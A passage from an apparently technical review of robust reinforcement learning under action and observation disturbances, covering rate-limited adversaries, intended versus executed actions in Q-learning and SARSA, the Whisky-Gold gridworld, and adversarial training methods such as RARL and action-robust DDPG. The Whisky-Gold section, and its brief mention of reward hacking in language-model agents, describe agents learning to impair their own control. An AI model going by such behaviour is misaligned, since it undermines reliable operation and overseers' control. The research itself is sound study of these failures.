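GRAD did better than the action-robust baselines when random noise replaced the chosen action with a probability of up to 0.2, although it had never trained with replaced actions. Random replacements are much milder than the worst-case ones in the PR-MDP, so this result doesn't show that training on slow shifts protects against an adversary that replaces actions.

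These comparisons can't separate the effect of the populations from that of the rate-limited adversary, since no agent in the action tests had only one of the two. The tests on disturbed observations included an agent trained against a rate-limited attacker without populations. In those tests, GRAD's average return under rate-limited attacks was 45 percent above the strongest baseline's, which suggests that the populations add a benefit beyond that of the rate-limited adversary. When the adversary could disturb both observations and actions, GRAD beat the baselines by at least 10 percent under rate-limited attacks, and by more than 20 percent on Humanoid under standard attacks.

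Liang and colleagues also tried an attacker with a longer memory, whose next perturbation had to stay close to the average of its last ten. GRAD again outscored baselines built for observation attacks on each of the five robots, with 2,736 on Humanoid compared with 2,017 for WocaR-PPO. Its advantage was smaller when they changed the robots' physics instead. With a stiffer foot joint on Walker2d, for example, GRAD scored 4,204 and the better of two other methods scored 4,129, a difference well within the spread of the results.

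GRAD's main drawback is computing time, because every round trains two new policies. It needed 10 million simulation steps on the three simpler robots, which took about 20 hours on a single V100 graphics card, and 20 million steps on Ant and Humanoid, which took about 40 hours. That is practical for one robot in simulation, but it would be a problem for larger policies or for tasks that need a slow simulator.

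### Can a restriction make an attack stronger?

Liang and colleagues argue that the rate limit can make an adversary more dangerous, because a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than pushes that alternate between left and right, and because a smaller set of options makes a good attack easier to find. In support, they report an experiment with observation attacks on WocaR-PPO, where an attacker with $\bar\epsilon$ at 0.02 did well, but the agent's return rose as they loosened the limit.

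If both attackers play optimally, one with limits on the size and rate of change of its perturbations cannot do more damage to a given agent than one with only the size limit. Every sequence of perturbations that satisfies both limits also satisfies the size limit alone, so the attacker without the rate limit can copy any rate-limited attack. If it does less harm, its training has failed to find an attack that was available to it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rate limit helps the search, but it is not evidence that slow disturbances are inherently worse than fast ones.

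An agent's return under a trained attacker is only an upper bound on its worst-case return, and a poor search for attacks leaves that bound too high. Any rate-limited attack is also allowed under the standard attack's rules, so researchers who run both tests should report the lower of the two returns as the result for the standard attack.

How much the rate limit weakens an adversary depends on the agent. For the cart with $k = 0.5$ and no memory, the worst attack is a constant error of 0.1, which moves the cart 0.2 off the mark. A rate-limited adversary can build up to the same error in a few steps. With $k = 1.5$, the controller overshoots the mark at every step, and the worst attack changes sign with each overshoot. Without the rate limit, the adversary can again push the cart 0.2 off the mark, but with $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$ it can reach only 0.08. Training only against slow errors would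 therefore not reveal the second controller's weakness to alternating ones.

### Sharing a budget across time

Lee and colleagues also use the words "temporally coupled", but for a different constraint. Their look-ahead attacker has a total budget $B$ for a window of $H$ steps, and nothing limits the change from one step to the next, so it can use most of the budget in a burst. They compare it with a myopic attacker, which has the same total budget over the window but can use at most $b = B/H$ at each step, and which ignores how its perturbations will combine later.

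On the lunar lander with a window of five steps and a budget of 3, only the look-ahead attack noticeably reduced the agent's reward. With a budget of 5, the myopic attack also had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack did severe damage. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened both. The look-ahead attack was also generally stronger on a simulated two-legged walker and three MuJoCo robots, although on HalfCheetah even the myopic attack did serious harm with a budget of 2. Each comparison covered only ten episodes, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single gap. An agent that seems safe against a myopic attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a look-ahead attack with the same total budget.

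The advantage shrank as the budget grew. One likely reason is that the lander's commands run from −1 to 1, so a shift of 2 can already turn any command into any other, and a larger shift adds nothing. A large enough burst is therefore an abrupt distortion in the sense used here, even though the attacker only adds a shift.

Lee and colleagues compared concentrating the budget in a few strong bursts with spreading it over many weaker perturbations. Bursts generally did less damage because the agent had time to recover between them. In the lander, a burst might cut the main engine, but the agent could often fire it again before hitting the ground. Under continuous disturbance, it had no such chance and drifted into a state it couldn't recover from. This is consistent with the view that persistence matters, although an attack spread over time doesn't have to keep pushing in the same direction.

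### When the machine itself drifts

The best evidence on whether slow disturbances call for different training comes from work on physical parameters that drift. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) lets an adversary change three physical parameters of each robot while it walks, by at most $L$ per step. As with the motor that weakens as it heats up, an agent that observes the current parameters can treat them as part of the state. If it can't observe them, there may be no best policy that depends on the state alone.

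A version of M2TD3, a robust learning algorithm, was trained for each case. In the test, the adversary could change each parameter by at most 0.001 per step on a scale from 0 to 1, so it needed 1,000 steps to cross the range. The scores in the table are averaged over five robots and scaled so that 0 is the score of TD3, an ordinary algorithm, and 1 is the score of standard M2TD3. The static test keeps the parameters fixed and takes the worst score from 1,000 combinations of them.

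| Training | What the agent sees | Slow drift | Worst static case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted adversary | State only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unrestricted adversary | State and parameters | 1.39 | 1.31 |
| Slow adversary | State only | 2.90 | 1.02 |
| Slow adversary | State plus the previous state and action | 2.10 | 0.58 |
| Slow adversary | State and parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 |
| Random parameters, no adversary | State only | 1.47 | 0.52 |

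The two rows in which the agent sees the parameters give the cleanest comparison, since only the training adversary differs. Policies trained for sudden changes were too cautious for slow ones and scored 1.39, compared with 3.07 for policies trained for slow changes. Even training on random parameters with no adversary beat standard M2TD3 under slow drift. Zouitine and colleagues also checked that the test adversary's training had converged, so it is less likely that these results reflect a failure to find harmful parameter changes.

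Agents that saw only the state did better on average than those that also saw the previous step, but this unexpected result is due to Humanoid. Without Humanoid, the slow-trained agents average 2.62 with the state alone, 2.98 with the previous step and 3.41 with the true parameters, which is the expected order.

Agents trained with slow changes did no better than standard M2TD3 in the static test, and on Ant they lost almost all of M2TD3's advantage over ordinary training. An agent trained only for gradual drift can therefore do poorly on a machine that starts at an extreme setting. These results also concern masses and other physical parameters, so they apply to actions only to the extent that a change in physics has the same effect as a changed command.

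### Recent work on errors that persist

Few researchers have followed up directly on rate-limited action errors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the strength limit on its perturbations constant through each episode, and lists this as a limitation because the strength may vary in real applications. *Taming the Adversary* argues that models in which an adversary perturbs or replaces actions are better suited to uncertain actions than to persistent disturbances to the dynamics. These models do cover persistent action errors, because the adversary can distort actions steadily, but they also make the agent prepare for sudden reversals that a persistent fault would never produce.

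*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) combines abrupt errors with a slowly changing error rate. Its slippery maze randomly replaces the agent's intended actions, and the probability of a slip drifts gradually over 10 million training steps. Each error is as abrupt as in the PR-MDP, but the agent can learn from recent slips how careful to be. This may be a better model of a floor that slowly gets wet than either a fixed alpha or a drifting shift.

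The most direct successor to the rate limit of Liang and colleagues concerns observations. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, train agents that must collect reward while keeping a safety cost low, and let the rate limit grow with the size of each perturbation:

$$\bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha \lVert p_{t-1} \rVert,$$

where $\alpha$ is a growth factor between 0 and 1, unrelated to the alpha of the PR-MDP. The attacker therefore starts gently and becomes more erratic. If perturbations can't exceed 0.1, the rate limit starts at 0.02 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, an attacker at full strength raises the limit by 0.01 per step. After 18 steps it reaches 0.2, twice the maximum size, and no longer restricts anything. For most of a long episode, this would be an ordinary attack.

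Under this attack, TCRL had the lowest safety cost in all four tasks. When a ball had to run between two boundaries, the cost was 1.56, compared with 29.32 for the next-best method. When a car circled a hazard, it was 2.38 against 2.72, a difference well within the spread. But TCRL agents also earned more reward under attack than without it in every task, for example 900 instead of 760 with a car on the straight course. Xu and colleagues credit the defence, but a weak attacker explains the result at least as well. The attack was meant to lower the reward and raise the cost, with less weight on the cost. By that measure, it did worse than leaving the observations alone, because the small rise in cost counted for far less than the increase in reward.

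## Whether the learner records the intended or the executed action

A disturbance during training changes the policy only through the data used in the learning update. When a fault replaces the action the policy chose with another, the algorithm can attribute the outcome to either the intended action or the executed one, and which one it records can reverse what the agent learns.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse picks a direction, but it may slip on ice and go the opposite way. Suppose the mouse goes where it intended only a quarter of the time.

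Suppose a mouse on slippery ice gets the cheese with probability 0.9 if it moves right and 0.1 if it moves left, but the ice reverses its chosen move with probability 0.75. If the mouse records the moves it executes, it learns that right is worth 0.9 and left 0.1, however slippery the ice is. It therefore chooses right, usually slips left, and gets the cheese with probability $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. If it records the moves it chooses, it learns that choosing right is worth 0.3 and choosing left 0.7, so it chooses left. Both sets of values are accurate, but the mouse should use the second to decide because it controls only its choices.

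### A model of modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define a modified-action MDP as an ordinary MDP with one extra component, a function $P_A(a' \mid \pi, s)$. It gives the probability that the environment executes $a'$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. If the disturbance responds only to the state and the intended action $a$, this reduces to the familiar case

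$$P_A(a' \mid \pi, s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, D(a' \mid s, a).$$

The general form also allows the disturbance to depend on the whole policy. For example, engineers may round the weights of a policy network to fit it on a small chip. The resulting change in the robot's actions depends on every weight.

### What Q-learning and SARSA converge to

Langlois and Everitt assume that the learner observes the executed action $a'_t$ and updates the table entry for that action:

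$$Q(s_t, a'_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a'_t) + \lambda\big[r_t + \gamma\, v_{t+1} - Q(s_t, a'_t)\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $v_{t+1}$ is an estimate of the next state's value. The algorithms differ only in this estimate:

- Q-learning uses the highest value in the next state, $\max_b Q(s_{t+1}, b)$.
- Virtual SARSA draws an action $b$ from the policy and uses $Q(s_{t+1}, b)$, even if the environment then executes something else.
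- Empirical SARSA waits for the next executed action and uses $Q(s_{t+1}, a'_{t+1})$.

Without a disturbance, the two versions of SARSA are the same algorithm.

If the learner records the executed action, Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the undisturbed MDP. The reward and next state depend on the executed action, and the maximum in the update estimates the best return without further disturbance, so the disturbance affects only which entries the algorithm updates and how often. The proof requires the environment to keep executing every action in every state. A disturbance can prevent this even when the agent explores. For example, if a fault always blocks the reverse gear, the learner gets no data about reversing, however often it tries.

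Virtual SARSA converges to the same values if its policy gradually stops exploring. Empirical SARSA, if it converges, learns values that include the effects of future disturbances, but it ignores the disturbance on the current step when it picks the action with the highest value. The mouse's case has no later step, so empirical SARSA makes the same mistake as Q-learning.

Empirical SARSA sometimes has nothing to converge to. Langlois and Everitt construct an example with one decision state and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 is always worth 2, action 2 is always worth −2, and action 3 pays 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The disturbance replaces action 3 with action 2 only when the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy sometimes chooses action 1 instead, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always choose it. Once it does, the disturbance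 starts, the value of action 3 falls to $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, and action 1 becomes the best choice again.

Direct reward maximisation avoids these problems. An evolution strategy, for example, tries out whole policies, compares their total returns and moves towards the better ones. It doesn't need to attribute rewards to individual actions, so it accounts for both current and future disturbances. However, it ignores the structure of the MDP, which usually makes the search much harder.

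### The Whisky-Gold experiment

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a task in which the agent can damage its own control. The episode ends when the agent reaches the gold, which gives a reward of 50. A flask of whisky on the way gives a reward of 5, but an agent that drinks it takes random actions 90 percent of the time from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of about eleven steps in reaching the gold cancels the gain from the whisky. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

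Rainbow, which uses the Q-learning update, learned to drink from the flask. When the researchers replaced that update with SARSA's, it learned to walk around the flask. They suggested that the results differed because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, while SARSA is on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it follows.

Langlois and Everitt tested this explanation with simple tabular learners on a smaller grid, four squares wide and two high. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so they made the drunken moves tend away from the gold. The results were:

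| Algorithm | Disturbances it accounts for | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | None | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Later ones, but not the current one | No |
| Evolution strategy | All | No |

Every run of a given algorithm ended with the same behaviour. The paper reports 10 runs per algorithm in the description of the experiment and 15 in the captions to the learning curves, but the discrepancy hardly matters here because each algorithm's runs agreed.

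Virtual SARSA is on-policy and still drinks, so the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning can't be the whole explanation. The behavior depends on how the algorithm values the state after drinking. Q-learning gives it the value of a straight walk to the gold, which a drunken agent will rarely manage. Empirical SARSA uses the moves the agent actually makes, many of which lead away from the gold, so it learns that drinking lowers its return.

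The learner doesn't account for the current disturbance, but this does no harm in this task. As in the PR-MDP, the replacement doesn't depend on what the agent chose, so the best action to execute is also the best one to request. When the mouse is on ice, the disturbance reverses its choice, so the best action to request is different from the best one to execute.

Q-learning could also learn to avoid the whisky if it recorded the intended action. The random moves would then be part of the environment's dynamics, and Q-learning would learn that a drunken agent's intended actions achieve little. Langlois and Everitt derive this from their theory but don't report an experiment that tests it.

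A routine setting, the number of steps in each update, can have a similar effect. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several executed steps before it uses the maximum estimated value. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that with three steps the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky, so the experiment used a single step. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same task to agents built on language models.

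### Changing only the stored action

Shani and colleagues tested the effect of the stored action on larger problems. They treated an agent's own exploration noise as the disturbance and compared two ways of learning a policy that allows for it. The first keeps the executed action in the update but estimates the next state's value with the Q(κ) formula, using an average over the random replacements instead of the minimum. This requires knowing the replacement probability and the policy that supplies the replacements. The second stores the intended action and changes nothing else in the algorithm, so it needs no model of the noise. Shani and colleagues proved that both lead to the same policy, because the replacement again doesn't depend on the intended action.

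They then trained DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, on six simulated control tasks with Gaussian noise on every action. The modified version differed from the standard one only in storing the intended action instead of the executed one, and they did not retune it. The table gives mean returns over ten random seeds, first during training with the noise on and then in tests with the noise off.

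| Task | Noise on, executed stored | Noise on, intended stored | Noise off, executed stored | Noise off, intended stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 809 | 993 | 1,611 | 1,754 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,255 | 3,848 | 2,729 | 4,579 |
| Hopper | 1,864 | 2,566 | 3,099 | 3,037 |
| Humanoid | 1,281 | 1,703 | 1,688 | 2,154 |
| Inverted pendulum | 694 | 998 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Walker | 1,722 | 2,587 | 3,031 | 3,501 |

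Storing the intended action gave a higher return on all six tasks while the noise was on. With the noise off, the differences were smaller on most tasks, and the standard version was slightly ahead on Hopper. This roughly matches the theory, because the standard version's target is the policy that would be best without noise. The gains on HalfCheetah and Humanoid with the noise off probably have another cause, such as better training data from an agent that fails less often.

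The same change helped on Atari games where one wrong move can end an episode, even though only 1 percent of the training actions were random. In tests with less noise, the score rose from 9,049 to 12,846 on River Raid and from 1,720 to 2,686 on Frostbite, but fell from 402 to 392 on Breakout.

Adding action noise during training therefore doesn't by itself make every algorithm robust. An off-policy learner that stores executed actions can train under noise for millions of steps and still optimize for a policy suited to noise-free execution. Ignoring changes to its actions is a flaw when the changes are faults, but it can be desirable when they are human interventions, which Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, argue should count as external to the task.

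Developers can choose which action the learner records only when the software knows both, as it does with exploration noise, safety filters and deliberate overrides. A worn motor usually doesn't report the torque it delivered, so the learner can store only the command, and the fault becomes part of the environment. When both actions are known, the code's default may not be what the developer wants. In another task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the environment overwrites some of the agent's moves, the researchers had to change their Rainbow code to make it learn from the executed action.

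### The costs of storing the intended action

Storing the intended action can leave gaps in the data. If the agent requests the same action every time and only the disturbance supplies variety, the learner has no data on what other requests would do. Because of these gaps, Shani and colleagues could not prove that the simple version of their method converges. The version they could prove converges keeps a second table of values for executed actions and uses it to fill the gaps.

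*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) surveys 17 general methods for safety filters, or shields, which replace an unsafe action or move it to the nearest safe one. Eleven store the intended action, and six of these add a penalty when the filter intervenes. Only two store the executed action. The survey argues that storing executed actions suits off-policy algorithms better than on-policy ones, which are designed to learn from actions their own policy produced.

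A filter can also hide the differences between intended actions. If it reduces every command above 1 to 1, then commands of 1.2 and 3 have the same result, which doesn't show which was closer to the limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compare treating the filter as part of the environment with building it into the policy, and prove that the optimal values are the same under mild assumptions. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was inside the policy, although with suitable remedies that design could match or beat the other. When the filter is in the environment, the usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so a command of 3 is penalized more than one of 1.2. A saturated motor causes the same loss of information, but using such a penalty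 there requires knowing the motor's limit.

### When a disturbance can't count as part of the environment

Storing the intended action works for any disturbance that can be treated as part of the transition probabilities. It can fail when the disturbance depends on the policy's probabilities, as another experiment by Langlois and Everitt illustrates. The agent chooses among three arms with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment executes each arm with a probability proportional to $e^{-3\pi(a)}$, so the more probability the policy gives an arm, the less likely the environment is to execute it.

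Q-learning and both versions of SARSA learned to choose the best arm every time, which gave them an average reward of −0.46. Choosing at random would have given an average of 0. The evolution strategy put 65 percent of its probability on the worst arm and 2 percent on the best, and received a reward of 0.55.

Storing the arm that the agent drew wouldn't make Q-learning work here. The executed arm depends on the policy's probabilities, not on the draw, so under any fixed policy all three draws lead to the same average reward. We can still treat the disturbance as part of the environment if we define the action as the agent's whole set of probabilities in the current state and let the learner search over such sets.

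Even this isn't possible when the disturbance in one state depends on what the policy would do in others, as with the rounded network weights. Changing the policy for one state can then alter the executed actions in every state, so no fixed set of transition probabilities describes what the agent faces. Of the methods that Langlois and Everitt analyse, only direct reward maximisation still optimises for the best achievable return in that case. Their results don't establish what policy-gradient methods do. REINFORCE, the simplest of these, chose the best and middle arms almost equally often and earned −0.54, but they leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

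## Training the agent against a learned adversary

An agent that trains under random faults may rarely encounter the ones that would reduce its reward most. To find these, researchers train a second network, the adversary, alongside the agent and give it the negative of the agent's reward. Once the agent can cope with one disturbance, the adversary gets more reward by switching to another.

### An adversary that pushes from outside

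In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the method of Pinto and colleagues, the agent network trains for several rounds while the adversary network stays fixed, then the adversary trains against the fixed agent, and the cycle repeats. If the adversary stayed fixed permanently, the agent could overfit to its particular pushes.

The designer chooses where the adversary can push. On the one-legged Hopper, the adversary applies a horizontal and a vertical force to the foot, and on the two-legged HalfCheetah it pushes the torso and both feet. An adversary that acts through the robot's own actuators causes different errors. Joint torques can't reproduce an outside push on a robot in the air, and a force with two components can't reproduce every combination of errors in Hopper's three motors.

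Learned pushes can be more effective than the obvious ones. When a cart is moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel. The pole then falls unless the cart speeds up further, which may take it off the track. A push the other way would do less harm, because the agent could respond by slowing down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies performed better against these new adversaries than policies from ordinary training did, so they had learned more than how to beat the adversary they trained with. But the new adversaries used the same kind of force as the old ones, so this test doesn't cover faults in the motors.

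### Two actors and one critic

Tessler and colleagues moved the adversary into the action channel by modifying DDPG. Ordinary DDPG trains an actor $\mu_\theta$, which maps each state to an action, and a critic $Q$, which estimates the action-value function. The actor adjusts its weights $\theta$ to raise the critic's estimate. Action-robust DDPG adds a second actor, the adversary $\bar\mu_{\bar\theta}$, which adjusts its weights to lower the same estimate. Training repeats four steps:

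1. Combine the two players' actions as in the PR-MDP (the replacement version) or the NR-MDP (the blended version). Add exploration noise and execute the result.
2. Store the state, executed action, reward and next state in a buffer.
3. Update the agent and the critic $N$ times, using random batches from the buffer.
4. Update the adversary once.

An off-policy learner that stores executed actions can end up ignoring the disturbance, as the mouse on the ice did. Action-robust DDPG avoids this by including the adversary in the value that the critic learns to predict. In the replacement version this target is

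$$r + \gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s', \mu_\theta(s')) + \alpha\, Q(s', \bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s'))\big],$$

and in the blended version it is

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, (1-\alpha)\mu_\theta(s') + \alpha\bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s')\big).$$

The replacement target resembles the Q(κ) formula but uses the adversary network in place of the minimum over all actions. That minimum is easy to read from a table but hard to compute when actions are continuous torques.

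Let $J$ be the expected return when both players act. Its gradients have the same form in both versions:

$$\nabla_\theta J = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big], \qquad \nabla_{\bar\theta} J = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\bar\theta} \bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s)\, \nabla_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a)\big].$$

The average is over the states visited when the two players act together. The agent updates its parameters by gradient ascent and the adversary by gradient descent. Under replacement, each player uses the critic's gradient with respect to the action, evaluated at its own action, which is $a = \mu_\theta(s)$ for the agent and $\bar a = \bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s)$ for the adversary. Under blending, both use the gradient at the mixture $(1-\alpha)\mu_\theta(s) + \alpha\bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s)$.

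The critic must evaluate actions that can reach the environment. Under replacement, either player's action may reach it, so the expected value splits into one term for each player, as in the PR-MDP equations, and the adversary's current action drops out of the agent's gradient. Under blending, only the mixture of the two actions reaches the environment. The value is $Q$ at that mixture, and the chain rule gives a factor of $1-\alpha$ in the agent's gradient and $\alpha$ in the adversary's.

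A replacing adversary learns the worst action in each state, while a blending adversary learns the most harmful push against the agent's current action. In the one-step game with the squared reward, suppose that alpha is 0.1, the agent outputs 0.5 and the adversary outputs −1. Under replacement, the slope of the reward is 1 at the agent's action and −2 at the adversary's. The agent moves up towards 1 to raise the reward, and the adversary moves up towards 0, the worst action to execute, to lower it. Under blending, the executed action is 0.35, where the slope is 0.7 for both players. The agent again moves up, but the adversary lowers the reward by pushing down, so it stays at its limit of −1.

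### Tuning on one robot, testing on others

Tessler and colleagues tuned both versions on Hopper. They tried alpha at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 agent updates per adversary update. They also compared three kinds of exploration: none, noise on the actions, and noise on the network weights. They trained each configuration with five random seeds and tested each final policy for 100 episodes without an adversary, on robots whose masses had not appeared in training.

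Replacement worked best with alpha between 0.1 and 0.15, while blending was sensitive to its settings. Replacement also beat ordinary DDPG even without exploration noise, presumably because the adversary's interruptions supplied enough variety. For further tests, the researchers set alpha to 0.1 in both versions. They used ten agent updates per adversary update for replacement and one for blending, a ratio outside the range they list for the tuning runs.

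They then applied these settings to other MuJoCo robots without retuning. One test changed the robots' masses, and the other substituted a random action for the chosen one at various probabilities. On most tasks both versions outperformed DDPG. The replacement version beat the blending version on Hopper but not on all the other robots, so its advantage on Hopper may partly reflect the tuning.

The second test looks like the PR-MDP, but random replacement is much milder than the worst case the theory addresses, as it was on the cliff path. Good returns under random replacement are useful evidence about random faults, but they don't establish how an agent would do against an attacker. Testing that requires freezing the policy and training a new adversary against it, as Pinto and colleagues did with forces and Liang and colleagues later did with actions.

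On the inverted pendulum, where the agent must balance a pole on a cart, replacement training did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that an adversary with alpha at 0.1 may be too strong for the agent ever to learn the task. Retuning on the pendulum with a smaller alpha would help distinguish these explanations.

Another experiment reversed the update ratio, so that the adversary trained more than the agent. This led to worse policies, although in theory the change shouldn't matter for replacement, where the maximum and minimum are interchangeable. The total number of training steps stayed the same, so the agent received fewer updates, which could explain the result without any fault in the theory. The adversary may also have driven training more quickly towards a poor solution.

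### Does robust training help when nothing goes wrong?

Both groups report that training against an adversary improves performance even when there are no disturbances. Tessler and colleagues suggest that it acts as regularisation, stopping the policy from fitting the training conditions too closely.

Averaged over the 50 policies per task, RARL beat ordinary training on all four tasks harder than the pendulum. The comparison is less clear for the best policy from each method, shown here with the mean and standard deviation of its undisturbed reward:

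| Task | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |

RARL's best policy was 7 to 8 percent better on two robots and about 1 percent worse on the other two. RARL raised Hopper's average and reduced the variation between runs, but didn't improve the best run. At least on Hopper, the adversary seems to have prevented failed training runs rather than produced a better gait.

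No policy can beat the optimal undisturbed policy when there are no disturbances. If adversarial training raises the undisturbed reward, ordinary training must have fallen short of the optimum, and the gain should shrink as the ordinary algorithm improves. Adversarial training doesn't always produce this gain. Replacement training did worse on the inverted pendulum, and in Tan and colleagues' lunar-lander experiments, training against one of the two attacks lowered the undisturbed reward.

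An adversary adds unusual actions to the training data and makes the agent optimise a more cautious objective. To separate these effects, Tessler and colleagues let the agent collect data without the adversary, while keeping the critic's targets and both gradients the same. The blended version kept most of its improvement and lost only a little stability, so the objective must account for most of the benefit. Collecting data this way is also practical, because the agent can learn without executing the adversary's actions on a real machine.

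The replacement version lost the improvement. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the improvement requires both the adversary's data and the robust objective. The experiment supports the need for the adversary's data, but testing whether the robust objective is also needed would require an agent trained on that data with the ordinary objective, and the paper does not describe one.

The two versions may differ because of how well the critic can estimate the value of the perturbed actions. With actions between −1 and 1 and alpha at 0.1, the blended action is never more than 0.2 from the agent's own, so ordinary exploration produces data nearby. A replacing adversary may choose an action at the opposite end of the range. If neither the agent nor the adversary ever executes that action, the critic has to estimate its value without data, and that estimate enters every target with weight alpha.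 This explanation fits the result, but the experiment didn't test it.

Random noise can produce some of the same benefits. Kamalaruban and colleagues, who add noise to every gradient step, also applied their method to the ordinary objective, with no adversary. The resulting policies were about as robust as, or more robust than, those from standard gradient training on the robust objective. An improvement over plain DDPG is therefore weak evidence that the adversary was necessary.

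### Training the agent to avoid risk

An agent that maximises its average return may accept a small chance of disaster. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried to discourage such risk-taking in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The agent sees camera images and picks one of nine combinations of steering and acceleration. After every ten of its actions, the adversary takes full control for one step. This abrupt distortion is about as frequent as in a PR-MDP with alpha = 0.09, but follows a fixed schedule. The agent learns only from its own actions and treats the adversary's step as part of the environment's response.

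The reward is small for progress along the road and −2.5 when the car is damaged or stuck. To estimate risk, the value network has ten output heads that train on different samples of the data. With $Q_P$ for the agent and $Q_A$ for the adversary, the two players rank actions by

$$\hat Q_P = Q_P - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k[Q_P^k], \qquad \hat Q_A = Q_A + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k[Q_A^k],$$

where the variance is taken across the heads and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The agent thus avoids actions on which its heads disagree, and the adversary seeks them out.

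The penalty on disagreement between heads mainly discourages actions whose consequences the agent has not yet learned, which isn't quite the same as discouraging risky actions. If all ten heads have learned that an action leads to a crash one time in ten, their value estimates match and the penalty is zero. The penalty affects the agent's choices only during training, because in tests the agent ranks actions by the average of the heads' estimates.

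The table gives the average penalty per episode for damage or getting stuck, so values closer to zero are better. The random test replaced one action in eleven with a random one, and the adversarial test replaced it with one chosen by a trained adversary.

| Training | No disturbance | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single value network (DQN) | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten heads | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
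| Ten heads, random replacement | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten heads, random replacement, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary, risk terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training with random replacement barely helped against the adversary. Training with an adversary cut the penalty from 2.5 to 1.0, and adding the risk terms cut it further to 0.1, or one penalised step in about 25 episodes. Random replacements seldom caused a crash, because steering a car into a wall usually takes several deliberate moves in the same direction.

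In the last row, the agent avoids uncertainty and the adversary seeks it, so the improvement could come from a more cautious driver, a more dangerous opponent in training, or both. The figures average the best results of each method, which probably overstates how well they all perform, and they come from a single track. Pan and colleagues do not describe training a new adversary against each finished policy, so the last agent may also have benefited from facing a familiar style of attack.

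In tests without disturbances, training with random replacement reduced the penalty to 0.10, while training against the adversary reduced it to 0.30. The improvement in undisturbed driving therefore did not require an adversary in this task.

### Keeping the training stable

Pan and colleagues found that the agent never earned any reward if the adversary was present from the start, so they let the agent drive alone for the first 550,000 steps. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) makes the transition gradual. Its adversary at first plays partly at random, and a temperature setting makes it more rational as training goes on.

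The adversary can still learn faster than the agent and produce overly aggressive disturbances, according to *Taming the Adversary* (2026). The paper replaces the usual objective with the ratio of the agent's accumulated cost to the accumulated squared size of the disturbance, so a stronger disturbance helps the adversary only if it does proportionately more damage. The tests used outside forces and changed masses, so the benefit for disturbed actions is unknown.

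Training can also stall when neither player is too powerful. Kamalaruban and colleagues describe a toy game in which ordinary gradient training can get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium. They prove that, in continuous time, training gets stuck whenever the product of the two players' choices starts above 0.5. Newton's method, which uses exact curvature, doesn't help because it keeps that product constant.

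Kamalaruban and colleagues succeeded on the inverted pendulum, but they trained with blended actions, while the failure that Tessler and colleagues describe occurred with replaced actions. Whether noisy training would also fix the replacement version remains an open question. The main tests by Kamalaruban and colleagues changed masses and friction and did not perturb the actions.

The best evidence on action disturbances concerns another weakness, overfitting to a single opponent. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary is a single deterministic network, the agent can learn which way the wind will blow in each state and lean against it, but may then fall when the wind stops or changes direction. Their method, RAP, trains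 several adversaries from different random starts and draws one at random for each episode, so the agent can't rely on a particular wind.

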